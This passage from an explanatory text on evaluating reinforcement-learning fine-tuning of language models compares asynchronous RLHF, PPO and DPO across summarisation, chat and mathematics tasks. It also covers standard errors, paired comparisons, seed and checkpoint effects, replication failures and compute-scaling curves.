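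Running many side tests also makes false alarms likely. If training changed nothing, 20 independent tests, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one. Repeating the flagged test with new samples, or using a different test of the same skill, helps distinguish a real loss from a chance result.

Whether a real loss is acceptable depends on how people will use the model. A policy that follows formatting rules exactly but answers open questions poorly may be fine for filling in forms but useless as a general assistant. It is best to decide before training how large a drop on each side test would be unacceptable, because a researcher who has already seen a big gain on the main task will find it easy to excuse the losses.

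## Comparing training methods across tasks

One training method can beat another on summaries and lose to it on chat or mathematics. Which one looks better also depends on the number of test problems and training runs, and on whether researchers compare them at equal drift, samples or computing time. The study of asynchronous RLHF by Noukhovitch and colleagues is a good place to start because it uses all three kinds of task.

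### Asynchronous RLHF on three tasks

Standard PPO alternates between generating a batch of responses and training the policy on them. Asynchronous training does both at once on separate GPUs. This saves time, but the policy learns from "off-policy" data, meaning responses generated by an older version of itself. Noukhovitch and colleagues tested how much off-policy data each method can tolerate.

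Besides PPO, they used online direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO trains the policy on a fixed set of preference pairs, without a reward model, by raising the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. In online DPO, the policy generates new responses during training, and a reward model or a fixed check picks the better one.

| | TL;DR summaries | No Robots chat | GSM8K mathematics |
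|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | Pythia, 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1 8B | Rho 1B |
| Source of reward | Reward model trained on a gold reward model's choices | Reward model trained on GPT-4o's choices | Exact match with the final answer |
| Judge | The gold reward model | GPT-4o | Exact match with the final answer |
| Metric | Win rate against human summaries | Win rate against human responses | Pass@1 |
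| Drift measure | Perplexity | KL distance | Perplexity |
| Online DPO, synchronous and asynchronous | About equal | 57.2% and 57.2% | 52.2% and 52.6% |
| PPO | Tested with increasingly old data | 53.0% and 52.6% | 50.3%, from another paper |

TL;DR was small enough for dozens of runs. To control the age of the data, Noukhovitch and colleagues had the policy generate N mini-batches of 512 summaries and then train on them one after another. All the data is fresh when N = 1, but when N = 64, the last update uses summaries from a policy 63 updates old. PPO did best with fresh data, but its win rate fell as N grew. Online DPO was much more robust to old data and was the only method that still learned a reasonable amount at N = 64. Increasing the size of the policy also made training more robust to old data, but increasing the size of the reward model did not.

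The No Robots task, named after a dataset of 10,000 human-written demonstrations, tests whether the method still works with a larger model and responses of up to 1,024 tokens. GPT-4o is the judge, but it is not very independent because it also chose the responses that the reward model learned from. GSM8K avoids this problem because a fixed check scores the answers.

Perplexity here measures how unlikely the policy's text is according to the starting model. It is easier to compute than KL distance but can miss some drift. A policy that always wrote the starting model's most likely summary would have low perplexity, even though it had lost all variety and was far from the starting model in KL distance.

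The paper reports that asynchronous training was 38% faster on No Robots, but it gives two sets of times that support different meanings of "faster". In the main table, training time falls from 230 to 142 minutes, which is 38% less time. In an appendix, it falls from 213 to 154 minutes, which is 38% more work per minute. On GSM8K, asynchronous training cut the time from 218 to 129 minutes, or about 69% more work per minute. Asynchronous PPO on No Robots cut it from 507 to 446 minutes, or only 14% more work per minute.

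Noukhovitch and colleagues tested PPO on only two of the three tasks. They trained it with old data on TL;DR and ran it asynchronously on No Robots, but they did not run it on GSM8K. The 50.3% for GSM8K comes from *VinePPO*, which used different GPUs and about 650,000 sampled solutions instead of 512,000. (The text of the asynchronous study also gives this figure as 50.1%.) The study therefore does not show whether asynchronous PPO works on mathematics.

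Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Asynchrony*, describe asynchronous training as increasingly central to post-training. They found that with very old data, a few responses can dominate each update and make training unstable. Their method remained stable on mathematics and general reasoning with data up to 128 steps old.

### PPO and DPO

DPO uses the reward model's pairwise loss but replaces the score with the policy's own log ratio:

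loss = −log σ( β log[ π(y⁺|x) / ρ(y⁺|x) ] − β log[ π(y⁻|x) / ρ(y⁻|x) ] )

*Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) uses a small example to show a weakness of DPO's loss. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. The reference model writes the first two half the time each and never writes the third, and the only preference pair ranks the first above the second. DPO's loss is as low as possible whenever the second response has zero probability. A policy that writes the third response 90% of the time and the first 10% of the time therefore minimises the loss, although no one has judged the third response. The KL penalty in PPO rules this policy out because the reference model gives the third response zero probability. Real language models give almost every response some probability, so the problem is less extreme in practice, but DPO can still shift probability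 towards responses that the preference pairs do not cover.

Xu and colleagues then compared the methods on dialogue and programming. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 rated PPO's response better than ordinary DPO's 42% of the time and worse 30% of the time, with ties in the rest. PPO's lead was smaller against iterative DPO, which trains on new responses from the policy: PPO's response was rated better 36% of the time and worse 28%. The methods differed more on programming. The table gives the share of problems solved with five attempts on APPS, and with ten submissions chosen from 1,000 attempts on CodeContests.

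| Task and model | SFT | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory APPS, Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| Introductory APPS, Code Llama 13B | 33.7% | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| Introductory APPS, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContests, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

Ordinary DPO solved no CodeContests problems and often wrote meaningless code. PPO beat both kinds of DPO in these tests, but at seven billion parameters it did not beat the SFT model it started from.

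PPO's setup also mattered much more on the programming tasks than on dialogue. The first version of PPO solved only 18.0% of introductory APPS problems with the 34-billion-parameter model, far below SFT and iterative DPO. Normalising the advantages, using larger batches and slowly updating the reference model toward the policy raised this to 44.4%. With the same three changes on dialogue, PPO's score on a separate reward model rose only from 0.706 to 0.718, compared with 0.611 for DPO. Someone who had tuned PPO on dialogue alone might have stopped at the first version and concluded that DPO was better at programming.

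In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) covered more skills. They trained Tülu 2 13B, an SFT model based on Llama 2, with both DPO and PPO on five preference datasets and ran 11 benchmarks. PPO's average score was 0.7 points higher than DPO's, a small but statistically significant difference. The table shows the results by skill.

| Skill | PPO minus DPO, in points |
|---|---|
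| Coding | +2.9 |
| Safety | +2.3 |
| Reasoning | +1.3 |
| Instruction following | +0.1 |
| Factuality | −0.1 |
| Truthfulness | −2.5 |

PPO would look better than DPO in an evaluation of coding alone, and worse in an evaluation of truthfulness alone. Some of these averages also depend heavily on one dataset. PPO's advantage in safety comes mainly from training on Chatbot Arena votes, where its score was 12.1 points higher than DPO's. On the other four datasets, it was 0.2 points lower on average.

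Ivison and colleagues also varied the reward model for PPO, including its size and whether they trained it on UltraFeedback, a synthetic dataset, or on a mixture of datasets.

| Reward model | GSM8K | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of all benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 53.0% | 26.1% | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 51.0% | 25.7% | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 58.0% | 26.7% | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 51.5% | 31.6% | 61.8 |

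The larger reward model raised GSM8K accuracy by five points with UltraFeedback and the chat win rate by almost six points with the mixture. In each case, the other score barely changed. A researcher using only GSM8K would choose a different reward model from one using only the chat benchmark.

The five-point gain on GSM8K could also easily be due to chance, because the test seems to have had only 200 problems. Ivison and colleagues' GSM8K scores are all multiples of half a point, as they would be on a test of that size.

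On No Robots, Noukhovitch and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with online DPO four points ahead of PPO. This does not contradict the other two studies, because online DPO, unlike ordinary DPO, learns from the policy's new responses. The comparison may be unfair to PPO. Online DPO's responses averaged 286 to 291 tokens and PPO's averaged 220 to 229, so a judge that favours longer responses could account for some of the gap. The researchers also suspect that PPO was unstable and that they had not found its best settings.

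The evidence favours PPO over ordinary DPO for programming, and suggests a smaller advantage for dialogue. It is much less clear that PPO is better than versions of DPO that use fresh responses and a reward model.

### Standard errors and paired comparisons

If a model gets a share p of n independent test problems right, the standard error of its score is

√( p(1 − p) / n )

The same formula applies to a win rate without ties. For two models tested separately, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 1.4 times that of a single score. The table assumes scores near 50%.

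| Test | Problems or prompts | Standard error, in points | Gap equal to two standard errors, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, released test set | 1,319 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| AlpacaEval | 805 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| AIME, one year | 30 | 9.1 | 26 |

On GSM8K, online DPO scored 52.2% and PPO scored 50.3%, with the PPO result taken from another source. The 1.9-point gap is about one standard error of the difference, so it is weak evidence that online DPO is better, and the differences in hardware and sampling weaken it further.

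Claims that two methods are equally good need the same care. Noukhovitch and colleagues' No Robots win rates are all multiples of 0.2 points, which suggests they used 500 test prompts. If so, the identical 57.2% scores are compatible with a real difference of about six points in either direction. The GSM8K scores of 52.2% and 52.6% are somewhat better evidence of equality, since they are compatible with a difference of only about four points.

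A paired comparison can detect smaller differences without any new test problems. Both models attempt the same problems, so those that both solve or both miss do not affect the difference. If only the first model solves b of the n problems and only the second solves c, the difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n and its standard error is approximately √(b + c)/n.

A gap of 1.9 points on GSM8K is 25 problems. If online DPO had solved 115 problems that PPO missed, and PPO had solved 90 that online DPO missed, the gap would have a standard error of 1.1 points and would be about 1.7 standard errors. If the counts were 65 and 40, the gap would be 2.4 standard errors. Readers cannot tell which case applies from the two scores alone, so *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that papers also report pairwise differences between models, with the standard errors of those differences.

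Sampling many answers to each problem may reduce the standard error only slightly. Suppose a model solves half of the 30 AIME problems with probability 0.9 and the other half with probability 0.1. The standard error is 9.1 points with one answer per problem and still 7.3 points with 64, because another 30 problems might have been easier or harder. Treating the 1,920 answers as independent problems would wrongly give 1.1 points. *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for such calculations, notes that the correct standard error can be more than three times the one usually reported. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing in which standard errors from typical evaluation software were 40% to 60% too small.

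### Published gains that did not replicate

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar et al., 2025) retested published models under common conditions. It first measured how much scores vary when only the random seed for sampling answers changes, and reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across 20 seeds and nine models. The 15-point figure is probably a range between runs, because independent answers to 30 problems cannot have a standard deviation above 9.1 points. A later table in the paper gives standard deviations of at most 8.9 points for AIME 2024.

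Other evaluation details changed scores. Running the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on different computer clusters changed its AIME 2024 score by up to eight points. Changing the evaluation software made no difference for one model but lowered another's score from 22.2% to 17.7%. For small tests, the researchers recommend evaluating with at least ten random seeds.

They then retested models that other groups had trained with reinforcement learning from R1-Distill 1.5B, a small model fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. The table gives the mean and standard deviation over ten seeds for AIME and three seeds for MATH-500.

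| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill 1.5B, the starting model | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 | 84.9 ± 0.3 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 ± 4.6 | 24.7 ± 6.5 | 84.2 ± 1.1 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 | 86.6 ± 1.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 | 87.9 ± 1.2 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 | 87.8 ± 1.0 |

The developers of the Open-RS models reported gains of 10 to 15 points on several benchmarks, but Hochlehnert and colleagues found no significant improvement. Of the models trained from R1-Distill 1.5B, they considered only DeepScaleR's improvement robust across benchmarks.

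This verdict may be too harsh on some of the others. The figures after the ± sign describe how much single runs vary, and an average of ten runs is about three times as precise. STILL-3's six-point gain on AIME 2024 is about 2.6 standard errors if sampling is the only source of noise, although the researchers don't count it as a significant improvement. But its gain on AIME 2025 is 1.7 points, well within the noise. Averaging over seeds also doesn't make up for the small number of problems, so even a precisely measured gain on the 2024 set may not carry over to other problems.

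Reinforcement learning had larger effects on models without earlier training on reasoning. The Oat-Zero method raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 and from 20.7% to 28.0% on AIME 2024, but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret such results as overfitting to the older benchmarks. Contamination is another possible cause, since Qwen had memorised some of the AIME 2024 problems.

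They also conclude that supervised fine-tuning generalises better than reinforcement learning. Their results support fine-tuning as a practical way to improve a small model. But the comparison does not isolate the effect of the training algorithm, because the fine-tuned models learned from solutions written by larger models and the reinforcement learning runs did not have those solutions.

### Training seeds and checkpoints

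Researchers can sample a trained model's answers with different seeds to see how precisely they have measured that model. To compare training methods, they also need to know how much the result changes when they repeat the training. If repeated training runs have a standard deviation of two points, this variation alone gives the difference between one run of each method a standard deviation of about 2.8 points. Averaging five runs of each method reduces this to about 1.3 points, but using a larger test set does not reduce it.

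In Ivison and colleagues' paper, adding mathematics and coding prompts to PPO training lowered the average score of a 13-billion-parameter policy from 62.8 to 62.4. The same change lowered the average score of a policy based on Llama 3 8B from 65.8 to 58.9, and its reasoning score from 60.8 to 40.6. The new prompts may have suited the second model badly, or that run may have failed. Repeating the run with other seeds would help distinguish these explanations.

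Choosing the best checkpoint on the test set inflates its score. Suppose ten checkpoints are equally good on AIME 2024 and each score has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, as for R1-Distill. The highest score will be about seven points too high on average. A method also gains an unfair advantage if researchers test more of its checkpoints than its rival's. Choosing checkpoints on a development set avoids this bias.

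The best checkpoint can differ between tasks. Ivison and colleagues found that longer training kept improving AlpacaEval results while GSM8K and IFEval scores fell. If a paper takes the best score on each benchmark from a different checkpoint, it reports a set of scores that no single model achieved. It is fairer to choose one checkpoint by a rule fixed in advance and report all its scores.

### Equal drift, samples or compute

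Even with precise measurements, researchers have to decide what to hold equal when comparing two methods. Comparing them at equal KL distance shows which gains more quality for the same change to the policy. Comparing them after equal numbers of samples shows which learns more from each response, and comparing them at equal compute shows which produces the better policy for the same GPU time.

Comparing methods at the same number of summaries can lead to a different conclusion than comparing them at the same drift. In the TL;DR experiments by Noukhovitch and colleagues, PPO with old data had a lower win rate than PPO with fresh data after the same number of summaries. But when they plotted win rate against drift, all the runs fell on the same curve. Old data slowed PPO but did not worsen its trade-off between quality and drift, at least within the range they tested.

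Another experiment used idle GPU time to write four summaries per post instead of two, and trained online DPO on the best and worst of the four. The policy reached about the same win rate in half as many training steps, but it also drifted further. The change therefore gives better results at equal compute but worse results at equal drift. The higher drift matters most if the policy must keep skills that the reward does not measure.

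Methods that use the same number of samples can differ greatly in training time. On GSM8K, online DPO and RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO without a value function, each used about 512,000 sampled solutions. Online DPO scored 52.2% in 218 minutes, and RLOO scored 50.0% in 385 minutes. Online DPO was faster because it generated four solutions to each problem but trained on only two. VinePPO's published score was higher, at 53.4%, but it took about 68 hours to train. Nobody in the study trained online DPO for that long, so these figures cannot show which method is better with that much compute.

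Training methods can also be compared using the same number of preference labels. Ivison and colleagues used the same labelled pairs for PPO and DPO, which is fair if human labels are the main expense. PPO used more compute because the model also generated responses during training and learned from them.

### Compute-scaling curves

A comparison at one compute budget may not hold at a larger one. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, therefore compared whole learning curves. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems and kept 1,000 problems from the same source for validation. Every 100 steps, they sampled 16 solutions to each of these problems and calculated the average pass rate. They then fitted the curve

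R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / ( 1 + (C_mid / C)^B )

R₀ is the initial pass rate and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling the curve approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

The table compares two hypothetical methods that both start at 30%. Method 1 has a ceiling of 55%, a C_mid of 1,000 GPU-hours and a B of 2. Method 2 has a ceiling of 61%, a C_mid of 3,000 GPU-hours and a B of 1.5.

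| GPU-hours | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 42.5% | 35.0% |
| 4,000 | 53.5% | 48.8% |
| 8,000 | 54.6% | 55.2% |
| 16,000 | 54.9% | 58.7% |

A researcher who stopped at 4,000 GPU-hours would choose Method 1, although Method 2 is better from about 8,000 hours onwards.

Khatri and colleagues saw such reversals in real runs. Larger batches and longer responses slowed early progress but led to higher pass rates later. Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages, made little difference to the ceiling. The fitted ceilings varied by about two percentage points across three runs of the same method, so a smaller difference between methods is not convincing evidence that one has a higher ceiling.

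The researchers usually tested the curves by fitting them to the first 8,000 GPU-hours of training and then continuing to 16,000. In their longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results up to 100,000. Predicting later results is much better evidence than fitting data the researchers already had. The curves could predict results for stable methods, but some unstable methods broke down before reaching such budgets.

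A predictable pass rate on held-out problems does not guarantee progress on other benchmarks. In the study by Khatri and colleagues, the validation problems came from the same source as the training problems. The validation pass rate and scores on other benchmarks generally rose together, but with smaller batches the benchmark scores stopped improving while the pass rate was still rising. The researchers leave a full study of generalisation to future work.

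The ceiling is also hard to estimate early. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the curve with a simpler one in which performance rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute and never levels off. On average, both explained more than 99% of the variation in the data used to fit them. The paper notes that the plateau usually appears only with more compute than most researchers can afford. Before then, a fitted ceiling depends mostly on the choice of formula. Short runs can still help predict somewhat longer ones. Predictions for up to twice the compute used in fitting were reliable in mathematics but varied more in coding and planning.

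### Matching tasks to research questions

The table lists suitable tasks for common research questions, with the checks that each result needs.

| Question | Task | Metric | Necessary checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a new PPO implementation work? | TL;DR or GSM8K with a small model | Win rate over the SFT model, or pass@1 | Compare with published results, read sample responses and repeat with several training seeds |
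| When does overoptimisation begin? | TL;DR with a gold reward model | Gold reward plotted against KL distance | Train past the peak and confirm the decline with human judges |
| Which method produces better chat responses? | Prompts on which the policies win about half their comparisons | Raw and length-controlled win rates | Use judges that had no part in the reward, and compare responses to the same prompts |
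| Which method improves mathematical reasoning more? | GSM8K for models with about one billion parameters, MATH for about seven billion | Pass@1, with pass@k if users will sample many answers | Use new problems, several model families and runs with random rewards |
| Does a method save time without losing quality? | A task with long responses, such as No Robots or mathematics | Quality plotted against GPU-hours | Use the same hardware, measure drift and report an interval for the difference in quality |
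| Will a method still be better with more compute? | At least 1,000 held-out problems, plus a separate benchmark | Fitted curve of pass rate against compute | Predict the second half of a run from the first, and repeat the runs |
| Did training damage other skills? | A set of side tests chosen before training | Change from the starting model on each test | Fix one checkpoint for all tests and repeat any test that shows a fall |
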